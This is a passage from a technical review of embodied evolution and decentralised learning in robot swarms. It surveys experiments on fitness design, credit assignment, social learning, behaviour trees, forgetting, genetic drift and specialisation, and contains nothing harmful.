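Haasdijk explains this by comparing the strength of the two pressures. He measured how closely a genome's number of offspring followed the number of pucks collected or, in runs without a task, the distance travelled. The link with pucks was clearly stronger than the link with distance at penalties of up to 20%, and slightly stronger at 50%. So a designer who adds a task score cannot assume that the need to survive will limit the score's influence. If the score counts deliveries and ignores damage, evolution may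 favour robots that wear themselves out.

Designers might try to avoid this conflict by rewarding the task with a longer life, so that robots that work more also survive longer. *Increasing Reward in Biased Natural Selection Decreases Task Performance* (Haasdijk, 2016) describes a study with Eigenhuis that tested this approach. Robots chose genomes at random, not by score, but each puck a robot collected extended its lifetime. The robots learned to collect pucks, but they collected fewer as the bonus grew, in every setting the researchers considered.

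This is partly because longer lives left fewer opportunities to spread genomes. In MONEE, for example, a robot that works for 2,000 steps and then listens for 200 spends about 9% of its time as an egg. If its working life doubles, that falls to less than 5%, so there are fewer eggs to find at any moment. But selection was also weaker when robots did have an opportunity to spread their genomes. Haasdijk concludes that a large reward overemphasises one aspect of behaviour and stops evolution from exploring others. Raising the reward to fix the swarm's poor performance would have made it worse.

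### The credit assignment problem

So far each robot has counted its own pucks, which is reasonable if the robots work separately. When they work together, a robot's own count can be a poor measure of how much it contributes to the group's result. Working out each robot's contribution is called the credit assignment problem.

Suppose robot A collects 6 objects when it works alone and robot B collects 4, but together they collect only 8 because they get in each other's way. If A starts and B joins, A adds 6 and B adds 2. If B starts and A joins, each adds 4. Averaging over both orders gives A a contribution of 5 and B a contribution of 3, which add up to the team's total of 8. This average is the Shapley value, a standard measure from cooperative game theory.

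With more robots, one has to know how well every possible group would do. Cazenille and colleagues explain that the number of groups grows exponentially with swarm size. Two robots can form four groups, counting the empty one, while ten can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and fifty can form 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. At one minute per trial, testing every group would take 17 hours for ten robots and about two billion years for fifty. One would also have to repeat the trials to reduce noise, and start again whenever a controller changed.

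The trials must also take place under the same conditions, with some robots removed each time. Bredeche and colleagues note in their 2018 review that this is possible in simulation or a controlled experiment, but not during a deployment. Less demanding approximations exist, and robots can share information to estimate the group's performance, but Cazenille and colleagues say that neither solves the general problem.

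Designers therefore use local scores. In all the work with robot tasks that Bredeche and colleagues reviewed, each robot judged its own performance independently of the others. In their example, a swarm brings food back to a nest. Each robot may do well by heading for the largest patch of food, but the group might bring back more if some robots went elsewhere.

A simple game shows how such a score can lead a swarm to a bad result. Two robots carry objects to a nest, and each can spend some of its time clearing debris from the other's path. Clearing costs a robot 1 point of its own score and gains the other robot 2. If neither clears, both score 2. The table gives the score of the robot in each row:

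| | The other robot clears | The other robot only collects |
|---|---|---|
| **This robot clears** | 3 | 1 |
| **This robot only collects** | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the other robot does, a robot scores 1 point more by only collecting. In a well-mixed swarm that selects on this score, the genomes for collecting will therefore spread until no robot clears, and the average score will fall from 3 to 2. If a mutation then makes one robot start clearing, its score drops to 1 and its genome is unlikely to spread. This state, in which no player can do better by changing only its own behaviour, is called a Nash equilibrium, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

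Evolution worked correctly here in that it favoured the higher-scoring genome at every step. The fault is in the score, which leaves out the benefit to the other robot.

A swarm can get stuck on a lower-scoring behaviour even when the score covers everything that matters. Suppose a robot can collect small objects for 3 points or try to move a heavy crate, which gives 4 points if its partner helps and nothing if it does not. Both robots score highest when they move a crate together. But with random partners, trying to move crates scores higher on average only if more than 75% of the swarm does it (4 × 0.75 = 3). A swarm that starts from random genomes will probably be below that level and settle on small objects. This is a version of the Stag Hunt, which Cazenille and colleagues discuss alongside the Prisoner's Dilemma.

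### Why robots sometimes help one another

In these games, robots meet at random. In a real swarm, genomes travel over short distances, so neighbours often have similar ones. A robot that helps its neighbour may then be helping a copy of its own genome, so helpful behaviour can spread even though it puts the helper at a disadvantage.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton stated this as a rule in 1964: altruism can spread if C/B < r, where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the other individual, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness is roughly how much more likely the two are than a random pair to share the genome. In the debris game, C is 1 and B is 2, so clearing can spread if r is greater than one half.

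*Surviving the Tragedy of Commons* (Montanier and Bredeche, 2011) tested whether mEDEA could produce such behaviour. It put 100 simulated robots in an arena with 800 food items, each holding up to 50 units of energy, and let every robot decide how much of an item to take. The more a robot took, the longer the item needed to grow back. A robot that took half let the item grow back sooner for others, but got less energy for itself.

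The experiments covered 16 maximum regrowth times for food, from 25 to 400 steps, with 600 runs of each. When food grew back quickly, robots took nearly all they could. Once the maximum reached about 100 steps, they began to leave behind energy they had room to store, although no fitness function rewarded them for this. As food became scarcer still, fewer robots stayed active, so restraint did not fully make up for the shortage.

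This result is encouraging because the swarm developed a useful behaviour that a simple count of food collected would have penalised. However, the behaviour depended on which robots met. *Evolution of altruism and spatial dispersion* (2013) reports that altruism correlated strongly with the way robots spread out in space, but that other interactions in the environment could mask this correlation. A designer therefore cannot safely assume that a swarm that shares food in one place will do so in another.

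Another way to align the robots is to give them all the same genome. The group's score then belongs to that genome, so the credit doesn't have to be divided among the robots. Cazenille and colleagues note that this is efficient for offline evolution, but it needs a central coordinator to distribute each genome and collect the results.

### Rewarding robots for accurate predictions

Kaiser and Hamann (2024), in *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*, use this solution together with an unusual fitness function that mentions no task. Each robot has two neural networks. One, the actor, controls the motors. The other, the predictor, forecasts what the robot's sensors will read at the next time step. With sensor values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the fitness is:

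```
F = 1 − average difference between predicted and actual sensor values
```

The average covers all the sensors, all the robots and the whole trial, so F is 1 if every prediction is perfect. A genome specifies both networks, so it can score well either by predicting better or by making the robot behave in a way that is easy to predict.

A robot could just find a dark, quiet corner and stay there, but Kaiser and Hamann argue that this is harder in a swarm, because the other robots are part of each robot's surroundings and keep changing them. In a simple simulation of 100 robots on a grid, the swarms formed different patterns, such as lines, pairs and clusters, depending on how crowded the grid was.

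In more realistic simulations of ten wheeled robots, the objection proved partly right. Most evolved swarms stood still or turned on the spot, and they showed less variety than swarms with random networks. Many of the stationary swarms used a safety rule the researchers had programmed, which stopped robots when they came too close to one another or tried to drive straight out of the arena. The rule prevented collisions as intended, but it also made it easy to raise the score, because a robot held in place gets constant sensor readings, which are easy to predict.

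Kaiser and Hamann then evolved controllers on four real robots in a 2.2 by 2.9 metre arena scattered with small wooden cubes. A fifth robot outside the arena sent the same genome to all four, collected their scores after ten seconds and decided what to try next. The robots therefore learned during operation, but not in the decentralised way that embodied evolution requires.

The experiment had five runs of about 65 minutes, each with 350 evaluations, but one ended early because of connection errors and was excluded. In the other four, the median of the best scores reached 0.91. In three of these runs, the robots cleared the cubes out of their way early on and ended up driving in circles. In the fourth, they drove backwards. The robots did predict their sensor readings well, as the high score indicates, but the score doesn't measure whether their behaviour was useful.

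Designers can steer this method by fixing some of the predictions in advance. In the grid simulation, Kaiser and Hamann made the robots always predict neighbours directly in front and behind. On a grid of 20 by 20 cells, the share of runs that produced lines rose from 25% to 90%. When they also made the robots predict no neighbours anywhere else, every run produced lines. But the fixed predictions then amounted to a fitness function for a particular task, and the designers had to know which sensor readings the desired behaviour would produce.

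## Learning methods tested on real robots

Researchers have tried embodied evolution on real robots fairly often. Four of the six examples in Kuckling's tables ran on hardware, and Cazenille and colleagues consider this a better record than that of other fields in which groups of robots learn. The tasks have mostly been simple, though. *On an Immuno-inspired Distributed, Embodied Action-Evolution cum Selection Algorithm* (Semwal, Kulkarni and Nair, 2018) notes that most of this work evolves a single controller for jobs such as avoiding obstacles or driving to a light.

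The main obstacle is time, because a robot that needs 30 seconds per trial can test only 120 controllers an hour, and its battery may not last much longer than that. Kaiser and Hamann, for example, allowed 1,000 evaluations in simulation but stopped their real robots after 350 to spare the batteries. The methods that have worked on real robots differ mainly in how they produce a usable controller from so few trials.

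### Networks that grow

In Watson and colleagues' lamp experiment, evolution could change the network's four weights but not its structure. A designer who fixes the structure has to guess how complicated the task is. If the network is too small, no set of weights can solve the task, and if it is too large, the robots have too many weights to tune in the time available.

The odNEAT algorithm (online distributed neuroevolution of augmenting topologies) avoids this guess by letting the network grow. The network starts with every input connected directly to every output. Mutations change the weights and occasionally add a neuron or a connection. Each robot keeps a small population of genomes and exchanges genomes with other robots, so odNEAT combines encapsulated and distributed evolution.

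A network that has just gained a neuron often performs worse until its weights adjust, and ordinary selection might discard it before then. odNEAT therefore groups genomes with similar structures into species and makes members of a species share their fitness, which stops one species from crowding out the rest. It also labels each connection when it first appears, so that a robot combining two parent genomes with different structures can match up the connections they have in common.

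*Achieving Connectivity Between Wide Areas Through Self-Organising Robot Swarms Using Embodied Evolution* (Hansen, Nichele and colleagues, 2018) describes how odNEAT replaces controllers. Each new controller starts with a fixed amount of virtual energy, which the robot updates as it works. If the energy falls to a threshold and the controller has run for a minimum time, the robot drops it and breeds a new one. The robot also puts the old genome on a tabu list and rejects similar genomes from other robots. A controller that keeps its energy up can run indefinitely, unlike those in Boumaza's algorithm, which run for a fixed time. Hansen and colleagues used odNEAT only in simulation, for robots that had to form a chain and relay messages between two sites.

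### Three tasks on Thymio robots

The most thorough hardware tests of odNEAT come from Silva, Correia and Christensen (2017), in *Evolutionary online behaviour learning and adaptation in real robots*. They used Thymio IIs, small two-wheeled robots, and gave each one a Raspberry Pi computer to run the evolution. The robots worked in a walled arena one metre square and had three tasks:

- **Navigation:** one robot had to drive fast and straight while avoiding the walls.
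- **Homing:** one robot had to find a disc 10 cm across in the middle of the arena and stay there. Grey shading on the floor let it detect the disc from up to 25 cm away.
- **Aggregation:** three robots had to gather in the same end of the arena. Either end would do, but the middle third did not count.

Each robot scored itself. In the aggregation task, a robot earned nothing in the middle third. At either end, it earned 1 point per time step, plus 1 for each other robot at the same end. A robot with a good controller could therefore score only a third of the maximum if the other two went to the opposite end.

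Every set-up had five one-hour runs, each with time for 120 trials of 30 seconds. In homing and aggregation, each trial began with five seconds of unscored random driving. Silva and colleagues counted a navigation trial as successful if the robot scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Homing required the robot to stay on the disc for at least three seconds in a row, and aggregation required all three robots to stay together for that long.

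Some runs started from random genomes, and others started from the best controller evolved in a simulator. The simulated sensors gave either perfect readings, readings with random noise added, or readings recorded from the real robots. The table gives the average share of trials that succeeded.

| Starting point | Navigation | Homing | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random genomes | 38.0% | 3.7% | 11.5% |
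| Simulator with perfect sensors | 9.5% | 6.3% | 14.8% |
| Simulator with random noise | 6.5% | 3.8% | 8.7% |
| Simulator with recorded readings | 85.8% | 4.2% | 9.0% |

In navigation, starting from the most realistic simulator more than doubled the success rate, but starting from either of the others was much worse than starting from scratch. Silva and colleagues think the poor simulators led the search into a region where good controllers are rare. Starting from an unchecked simulator may therefore handicap the robots. In homing and aggregation, the differences between starting points were not statistically significant.

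The success rates cover all the controllers the robots tried during the hour, including the early ones, so they don't measure how well a finished swarm would perform. In aggregation, 11.5% means about 14 successful trials and 106 failures per run. Even the successful groups typically stayed together for only 8 of the 25 seconds. The robots found working controllers within an hour, which is an achievement on hardware, but the experiment doesn't show that a swarm left to evolve would do its job most of the time.

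Luck could also account for some successes. Three robots standing still at random places in the arena would all be in the same end 2 times in 27, or 7.4% of the time. But when Silva and colleagues removed the main parts of odNEAT, the success rate fell to 1.5%, so luck alone probably produced few of the successes. The rate was 5.7% without species and fitness sharing, 3.2% without mixing parents' genomes, and 2.5% without genome exchange between robots, so at least in this task the robots gained a lot from one another's genomes.

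### A changed task and slow wheels

Silva and colleagues then tested whether robots that had already learned to aggregate could adapt to a changed task. They took the group with the highest average fitness after the first hour and required it to gather in the middle third, where gathering had previously added nothing to fitness. The robots evolved for another hour, and 11.7% of their trials succeeded, almost the same rate as when robots started from random genomes on the original task. The earlier learning therefore did not seem to hinder them much.

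In another set of experiments, the researchers imitated a failing motor by limiting one wheel to between 50% and 75% of its top speed. They did this to one, two or all three robots and again let the group evolve for an hour. One might expect more faults to do more harm, but the opposite happened:

| Robots with a slow wheel | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| One | 3.0% |
| Two | 11.3% |
| Three | 14.7% |

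Silva and colleagues attribute the low first figure to how the robots share genomes. When only one robot had a fault, the other two kept evolving controllers for healthy wheels. These controllers made the damaged robot drive in circles, so it had to solve its problem alone. With two or three faults, the group searched more widely and found controllers that differed more from the old ones.

This may be right, but several slow-wheeled robots might also stay together by chance for the required three seconds, because a robot that drives in circles tends to remain in the same part of the arena. Silva and colleagues give no success rate for damaged robots with evolution switched off, which would help to separate the two explanations. Their statistical test also appears to treat every trial as independent, although trials in the same run share genomes, so it probably overstates how certain the differences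 are.

None of these experiments gives a recovery time. Fourteen successes an hour is about one every four minutes, but the first may have come early or late. Silva and colleagues chose to use the success rate rather than the time of the first success because a lucky starting position can make a single trial succeed. An operator who wants to know how long a damaged swarm will be out of action can conclude only that these robots found some working controllers within an hour.

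Silva and colleagues also see a problem with learning on a fixed schedule. If several robots are pushing an object together and one switches to a worse controller because its trial is over, the whole group may fail, even though nothing was wrong before the switch. They suggest that robots should learn to judge when they need new behaviour, but they did not test this on hardware.

### Copying what other robots have learned

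In social learning, a robot improves its controller through its own trials and also copies controllers from other robots. This is useful when trials are scarce. If ten robots each spend an hour learning, a robot that can copy the best result benefits from ten hours of trials.

Heinerman, Rango and Eiben (2015), in *Evolution, Individual Learning, and Social Learning in a Swarm of Real Robots*, tested this combination on physical Thymio IIs. Each robot inherited its sensor arrangement, which evolution could change, and learned its controller. In the basic system, the robots evolved and learned individually. In the extended one, they could also send their learned controllers to one another, which made them learn faster and end up with better controllers. Heinerman, Drupsteen and Eiben's *Three-fold Adaptivity in Groups of Robots* also combines evolution, individual learning and social learning.

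Copying works less well when robots differ, and the Thymio with the slow wheel was a rather extreme case. Even undamaged robots of the same model have slightly different motors and sensors. In *Benefits of Social Learning in Physical Robots*, Heinerman, Bussmann and colleagues point out that most earlier studies used identical simulated robots, so the benefits they found might not carry over to hardware. They therefore studied the exchange of controllers in a group of real Thymio IIs.

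Researchers also disagree about what copying improves. Some report faster learning, some better final performance and some both. *Importance of Parameter Settings on the Benefits of Robot-to-Robot Learning* (Heinerman, Haasdijk and Eiben, 2019) found no general explanation for these differences in the literature and examined the learning algorithm's settings as a possible cause. A designer therefore cannot expect the speed-up measured in one swarm to be the same in another.

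A robot need not copy a whole controller. Semwal and colleagues had LEGO robots build up a library of small controllers, each for a particular range of sensor readings. The method borrows from the immune system, where different antibodies deal with different invaders, and works as follows:

1. The robot reads its sensors and looks in its library for controllers made for similar readings.
2. If there are none, it creates a new one with random weights.
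3. Otherwise it picks the one with the best record, either from its own library or from those received from other robots.
4. It runs and evolves that controller until the readings move outside its range, and then goes back to step 1.

One setting determines how similar the readings have to be. If this setting is very large, a single controller must cover everything, and if it is very small, the robot must evolve a great many specialists. During the experiments, the robots created, improved and shared such libraries.

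This could help with another problem Silva and colleagues raise, that networks tend to forget an old skill when they learn a new one. A robot with separate controllers for open floor and for obstacles can improve one without changing the other. However, testers then have more controllers to examine in the library, as well as the moments when the robot switches between them.

### Behaviour trees that people can read

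It is hard to tell what a robot will do from the weights of its neural network. In *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors*, Jones, Winfield and colleagues (2019) therefore evolved behaviour trees, branching sets of conditions and actions that game developers use to control computer characters. The robot runs through its tree ten times a second, starting from the top. At some branching points it tries the branches in order until one fails ("if you see the object, drive towards it"), and at others until one succeeds ("avoid an obstacle or, if there is none, carry on with the task"). Any branch is itself a valid tree, so evolution can swap branches between trees without breaking them.

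Nine e-pucks, fitted with powerful graphics processors, had to push a frisbee towards one wall of a 2 by 1.5 metre arena. The score was the frisbee's average speed towards that wall divided by a robot's top speed of 13 cm per second, so it was negative if the frisbee went the wrong way.

To get around the shortage of trials, the robots tested candidates in an onboard simulator. Each robot kept 256 trees and ran each one for a simulated minute, with every robot in the simulated swarm using the same tree. It kept the best, bred new ones and broadcast its top tree. It also replaced its eight worst trees with the eight best it had received. Each round took about 12 seconds. Every two minutes, the robot loaded its best tree to drive its real motors.

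The robots carried out 3.9 million simulations across 20 runs of 16 minutes each. Running the same number of one-minute trials on one real swarm would have taken more than seven years.

In the last two minutes of a run, the average score was 0.21 in the simulator but only 0.085 in the arena, equivalent to a frisbee speed of about 1.1 cm per second. The real score exceeded 0.1, which Jones and colleagues treat as reasonable performance, in 11 of the 20 runs. In four runs the frisbee moved the wrong way. The average real score also rose unevenly, from 0.004 in the first two-minute period with an evolved tree to 0.061 in the fifth, then fell to 0.033 before reaching 0.085.

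In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the real score was lower than the simulated score in 19 of the 20 runs. They found a statistically significant difference in only two runs and attributed the differences in the rest to sampling error. That seems too generous, because sampling error should have made the real score higher about as often as lower. The most likely reason is the reality gap, perhaps together with the tendency of noisy selection to pick trees that scored well in the simulator by chance.

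The gap matters because it was supposed to be a problem of offline design. The researchers had tuned the simulator beforehand with recordings from the same arena, and added ten times the movement noise they had measured so that evolution could not exploit small errors. The robots did not correct the simulator during the run, so on unmodelled ground they would have kept evolving trees suited to the arena. They also relied on the laboratory's motion-tracking system for compass readings and the positions of their neighbours.

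The great advantage of the method is what people could do with the result. Jones and colleagues examined a tree that controlled seven of the nine robots at the end of one run. It had 134 nodes (conditions, actions and branching points). An automatic procedure removed the parts that could never have any effect, which left nine. In ordinary words, the tree does roughly this:

```
if an obstacle is close:
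    turn away from it
otherwise, if the frisbee is straight ahead:
    if facing the target wall, drive forward and push
    if facing the other way, turn on the spot
otherwise:
    circle anticlockwise, turning towards the frisbee when it comes into view
```

The designers had written the first rule themselves and placed it above every evolved tree. The rest came from evolution.

Jones and colleagues then simulated the tree to find out how it worked in a group. One robot could not push straight for long and sometimes drove the frisbee in a circle. Two robots kept each other on course, because when the frisbee drifted to one side, they switched between behaviours in a way that brought it back. The group's score grew faster than its size up to seven robots. The researchers used these findings to adjust four numbers in the tree by hand, which raised the score in simulation from 0.27 to 0.30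 for the full swarm and from 0.039 to 0.12 for a single robot.

However, none of the nine nodes refers to cooperation. Someone who read the tree could predict what one robot would do in a given situation, but the researchers had to simulate two robots to discover that they would steer the frisbee together. A readable controller makes collective behaviour easier to investigate but does not remove the need to investigate it. The researchers also analysed only one tree, after the run had ended, whereas during the run every robot changed its tree every two minutes.

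### Sixty-four robots that only copy

Another way to cope with few trials is to use many robots and give them very little to learn. Ben Zion, Fersula and colleagues (2021), in *Morphological computation and decentralized learning in a swarm of sterically interacting robots*, did this with 64 Kilobots, robots about 3 cm wide that move by vibrating. ("Sterically interacting" means the robots bump into one another.) The robots had to gather in a lit spot that covered 6% of a round arena 150 cm across. The light came straight down and was equally bright throughout the spot, so a robot could find the spot only by chance.

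The controller was a single artificial neuron with two weights, which together determined how bright the light had to be for the robot to stop. With the right weights, it drove around in the dark and stopped in the light. All the robots started with random weights and repeated these steps:

1. Average the last 250 light readings to get a score.
2. Broadcast the weights and the score to any robot within 7 cm.
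3. If another robot's score is higher, copy both of its weights.

At first, only a few robots stopped in the light. By the end, an average of about 40% of the swarm was there over four runs, slightly fewer than when the researchers set the right weights in advance. In simulations, the swarm needed roughly one and a half to two hours to reach this level.

A robot can have a high score because it happened to cross the light several times, and then spread bad weights to its neighbours. Ben Zion and colleagues call this "fake news". Their mathematical model shows when the swarm learns anyway. If x is the share of robots with the right weights, then:

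```
rate of change of x = k × (a − b) × x × (1 − x)
```

Here k depends on how often robots meet. When a robot with the right weights meets one with the wrong weights, a is the chance that the right weights replace the wrong ones, and b is the chance of the reverse. The right weights spread as long as a is greater than b. If the robot with the right weights has the higher score in 70% of these meetings, a − b is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the swarm learns at 40% of the speed it would reach with perfect scores.

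The model assumes that the robots mix freely. That was reasonable here because they could push past one another, whereas robots programmed to avoid all contact can block one another. In the field, a swarm might split into groups that rarely meet, and one group could keep the wrong weights for a long time. Some Kilobots had a similar problem because their random weights made them stand still in the dark, where few others came close enough to correct them.

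The robots' bodies also mattered. Each Kilobot sat in a plastic shell with springy legs that made it ten times faster, at about 5 cm per second. Ben Zion and colleagues estimate that bare Kilobots would have taken 100 times as long to learn, far beyond their battery life of a few hours. The team built two versions of the shell. Robots in one tended to push into the crowd at the edge of the light, while those in the other slid along it. In long simulations with the same software, about 55% of the first group got into the light, while the second stayed at about 40%.

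This experiment used no mutation. With only two weights, 64 random starts were likely to include some good ones, but this would not work for a network with hundreds. Copying also removes variety, so once nearly all the robots had the same weights, they would have had few alternatives to copy if the lighting changed.

The lack of mutation makes the swarm much easier to test, though. Every controller it could run was already on one of the 64 robots at the start, so an engineer could in principle have tested each one beforehand. As the robots copied one another, the number running each controller would still change, but no new controllers could appear.

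### Reinforcement learning and changes within a single network

Ben Zion and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning, the general name for learning from rewards by trial and error. Similarly, Bredeche and Fontbonne treat social learning in a swarm as a distributed form of reinforcement learning. The term more often refers to methods in which each robot uses its rewards to adjust its own controller step by step.

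There is less evidence from real robots that these methods work in swarms. Only one of the three multi-robot examples in Kuckling's tables used real robots. In that study, four robots learned to forage by Q-learning. A robot using Q-learning estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation and updates the estimate after every attempt. The other two studies, with up to ten robots, used only simulation.

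A robot's network can also change without rewards or genomes from other robots. In Hebbian learning, the connection between two neurons becomes stronger or weaker depending on how active they are. *Emergent Heterogeneous Swarm Control Through Hebbian Learning* (van Diggelen, Karagüzel and colleagues, 2025) uses this to make robots in a swarm differ without a designer assigning them roles. This would make inspection harder in one respect, because an inspector could not determine the current strength of the robots' connections from a list of the genomes they had exchanged.

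A language model like the one Li and colleagues used can also vary a swarm's behaviour with the situation, but the model itself stays the same during the mission.

### How long learning took

All the experiments in the table below took place indoors. The times are only roughly comparable, because "usable" meant something different in each case: regular arrivals at a lamp, some successful trials within an hour, a frisbee moving the right way, or 40% of the swarm in the light.

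| Method | What changes | Robots | Time to a usable controller | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene transfer (Watson and colleagues) | Four network weights | 8 | About 20 minutes | Indoors |
| odNEAT (Silva and colleagues) | Weights and structure of the network | 1 or 3 | Within 1 hour | Indoors |
| On-board behaviour trees (Jones and colleagues) | The whole tree | 9 | Within 16 minutes in 11 of 20 runs | Indoors |
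| Copying without mutation (Ben Zion and colleagues) | Two network weights | 64 | About 1.5 to 2 hours, judging by simulations | Indoors |

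## How behaviour shifts over a long mission

The robots keep replacing their controllers for as long as the mission lasts, even after they have found a usable one. A replacement can improve the swarm's behaviour, undo something the swarm had learned or make no difference. Most of the hardware experiments ended within an hour or two, so nearly all the evidence about longer periods comes from simulation.

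### Forgetting an old task

In *Lifelong Evolution of Swarms*, Leuzzi, Jones and colleagues (2025) changed a simulated swarm's task while its controllers were evolving. Five robots had to collect boxes of a target colour in a 5 by 5 metre arena and take them to one edge. They earned 1 point for picking up a target box and 2 more for delivering it, and lost 1 for picking up a box of the wrong colour. The target was red for 200 generations, green for the next 200, and then red again. During the green period the other boxes were yellow, so the robots met no red boxes and there was no selection for collecting them.

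A central computer kept 300 controllers and evolved them with NEAT, the algorithm that odNEAT adapts for robots without a central computer. Each controller's score was its average over ten trials of 50 simulated seconds each, in which all five robots ran that controller. The team repeated the experiment with five random seeds and averaged the results.

They measured what remained of the old skill in two ways:

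```
retention of the best controller = old-task score of the controller
                                   that is now best at the new task
retention of the population      = highest old-task score of any
                                   controller in the population
forgetting = best old-task score before the switch − retention
```

At the end of the first red period, the best controller scored 24.54, equivalent to about eight deliveries without a mistake. After 200 generations on green, the best controller scored 32.36 on green but only 2.08 on red, which gives a forgetting score of 22.46. However, another controller in the population still scored 14.64 on red.

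When the target changed back to red, that leftover skill probably helped the best score recover fully within 50 generations. After the first change, from red to green, the swarm had needed less than half as many generations to reach the same score on green as it had on red, presumably because finding boxes and carrying them to the edge works the same way for any colour.

However, Leuzzi and colleagues found the controller behind the figure of 14.64 by testing all 300 on the red task. Robots in the field would not know which genome had kept the old skill until they tried it. A swarm with one genome per robot would also need 300 robots to hold as much variety. With 100 controllers, the population forgot about as much as with 300. With 15, it forgot 1.38 points, but only because it had never learned the red task well.

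To protect the old skill, the team subtracted a penalty from each controller's score:

```
adjusted score = score on current task − λ × genetic distance from reference
```

The reference was the best red controller just before the switch. The genetic distance between two networks grows with the number of genes found in only one of them and with the average difference in weight across the genes they share. The number λ sets the penalty's strength. The idea comes from elastic weight consolidation, which keeps a single network's important connections close to their old values while it learns something new.

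| What the researchers measured | Green score | Red score after green | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best green controller, no penalty | 32.36 | 2.08 | 22.46 |
| Best of the whole population on each task, no penalty | 32.36 | 14.64 | 9.90 |
| Best green controller, same penalty in every run | 21.44 | 15.38 | 9.16 |
| Best green controller, penalty tuned for each run | 28.50 | 19.52 | 5.02 |

A penalty of λ = 11 in every run preserved much of the red skill but lowered the swarm's green score by a third. With λ = 20, the swarm failed to adapt to green. Tuning λ separately for each run gave a much better compromise, but this required repeating each run with different values, which a swarm on a mission cannot do. Its robots would also have to notice that the task had changed in order to save the right reference.

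The penalty also often reduced the population to one or very few species of similar networks, which leaves less variety for the next change.

The experiment shows how forgetting comes about, but it doesn't measure how much a real swarm would forget, because all the evolution was centralised and simulated. The time scale is also far from practical. Testing 300 controllers for ten trials of 50 seconds would take one real five-robot swarm almost 42 hours per generation. At that rate, the "rapid" recovery of the red task in 50 generations would take nearly three months.

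### Changes that happen by chance

Behaviour can also change when no controller is better than another. If ten robots carry equally good genomes and each robot picks its next one at random from all ten, the chance that no robot picks a particular genome is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. That genome is then lost unless a mutation recreates it. After enough rounds, every genome in the swarm descends from the same original genome. Biologists call such changes genetic drift.

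Drift works faster in small swarms. In a well-mixed swarm of N robots that all have the same chance of passing on their controllers, one lineage takes over after about 2N generations on average, which is about 20 generations for ten robots and 400 for 200. If each controller runs for ten minutes, the ten robots could lose all but one of their original lineages in a little over three hours. Mutation keeps altering the surviving lineage, so the shared behaviour may continue to drift. Drift may be why the 19 e-pucks in the "sun" experiment stopped gathering for a while although nothing around them had changed.

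Genomes rarely have equal chances of reproducing. Boumaza (2017), in *Phylogeny of Embodied Evolutionary Robotics*, recorded which genome descended from which while 200 simulated robots evolved to drive without hitting anything. After 100 generations, all the genomes descended from a single one of the first 200. With equal chances this would be expected to take much longer, so some genomes must have had a large advantage, either because they drove better or because their robots happened to be in good positions.

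Driving well helped a genome spread even when robots picked genomes at random, probably because robots that drove well also met more robots. The highest-scoring genome left the most offspring in almost one generation in four, while luck alone would have produced this in about one in 200.

### Why most swarms end up with one type

Some missions need specialists, with some robots searching while others carry. Bredeche and colleagues found in their review that cooperation evolves easily among robots of one type, but that a swarm splits into several types only under very specific conditions.

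Replacement makes it difficult for a small minority to survive. When 10% of the robots are type B, a robot that stores five genomes from random neighbours has a 59% chance of storing no B genomes. Even a robot running a good B controller will then switch to type A. The minority keeps losing members this way and can easily disappear before it becomes large enough to be safe.

Montanier, Carrignon and Bredeche (2016), in *Behavioral specialization in embodied evolutionary robotics*, tested which conditions let two types of robot coexist. They simulated 200 robots and two energy resources, with one gene determining which resource a robot could use. Each resource could feed only half the swarm, so all the robots could survive only if they split evenly between the two. The researchers placed the resources either far apart or in the same spot, and varied how strongly robots preferred high-scoring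 genomes. The table gives the outcomes of 50 runs for each combination, omitting runs in which the swarm survived with only one type.

| Choice of next genome | Resources apart: two types | Resources apart: died out | Resources together: two types | Resources together: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 18 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Best of 5 drawn | 8 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Best of 20 drawn | 3 | 12 | 0 | 34 |
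| Best of all received | 1 | 18 | 0 | 32 |

Even the best arrangement produced specialists in only 36% of runs. Strong selection was harmful here, although it had helped the robots of Fernández Pérez and colleagues collect food. A designer who does not know whether a mission will need specialists therefore can't pick a selection rule that suits both cases.

Distance helped because robots feeding at one resource mostly met robots of the same type. To test whether distance itself mattered, Montanier and colleagues used an abstract model in which 100 or 500 agents exchanged genomes only along fixed links. When each agent had very few links, two types always appeared, whatever the selection rule. They concluded that specialists need reproductive isolation, meaning that the types rarely exchange genomes, whether distance or something else is the cause.

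Unequal groups were harder to obtain. When one resource could feed 75% of the agents and the other 25%, more than half the runs with 100 agents produced both types, as did all the runs with 500. When the split was 90% to 10%, runs with 100 agents almost never produced both. It would be hard to evolve a swarm for a mission that needs one lookout for every nine carriers.

Robots can also select directly for variety. In Boumaza (2022), *Seeking Specialization Through Novelty in Distributed Online Collective Robotics*, each robot fed 128 sets of made-up sensor readings to every genome it had stored and chose the one whose motor outputs differed most from the rest. Without any geographical separation, some of the 200 simulated robots came to collect only red items and others only black. Some red specialists survived even when three quarters of the items were black. But the swarm collected fewer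 items than with any of the three selection methods that used the score.

*Evolution of a Functionally Diverse Swarm via a Novel Decentralised Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (Hart, Steyven and Paechter, 2018) presents an algorithm intended to maintain both variety and quality. Each robot kept a 15-by-15 grid, with one cell for each combination of distance travelled and colours collected. Each cell held the best genome found for that combination, and robots exchanged grids when they met. After 1,000 generations, swarms of 200 simulated robots showed a median of 87 to 94 distinct behaviours, depending on the version of the algorithm, compared with 69 for a form of mEDEA that selected by score.

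Hart and colleagues present this as evidence against the need for isolation. Their disagreement with Montanier and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because Hart's team counted different ways of doing one task, while Montanier's team required two groups to live on different resources. The grid works only if designers know in advance which traits will be worth preserving. It could reduce forgetting, since an old skill stays in its cell while the robots do something else. But a genome that no robot has run for days could suddenly control one again.

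### Why mixed swarms are harder to predict

An observer can learn a good deal about a swarm from any one of its robots if they all behave alike, but the performance of a mixed swarm depends on how the types work together. For example, in *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems*, Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues (2026) used offline evolution in simulation to produce "droppers", which released objects so that they slid down a slope, "collectors", which carried the objects from the bottom to a nest, and generalists, which did the whole job. Each controller evolved on a robot working alone, and the researchers then tested the robots in pairs.

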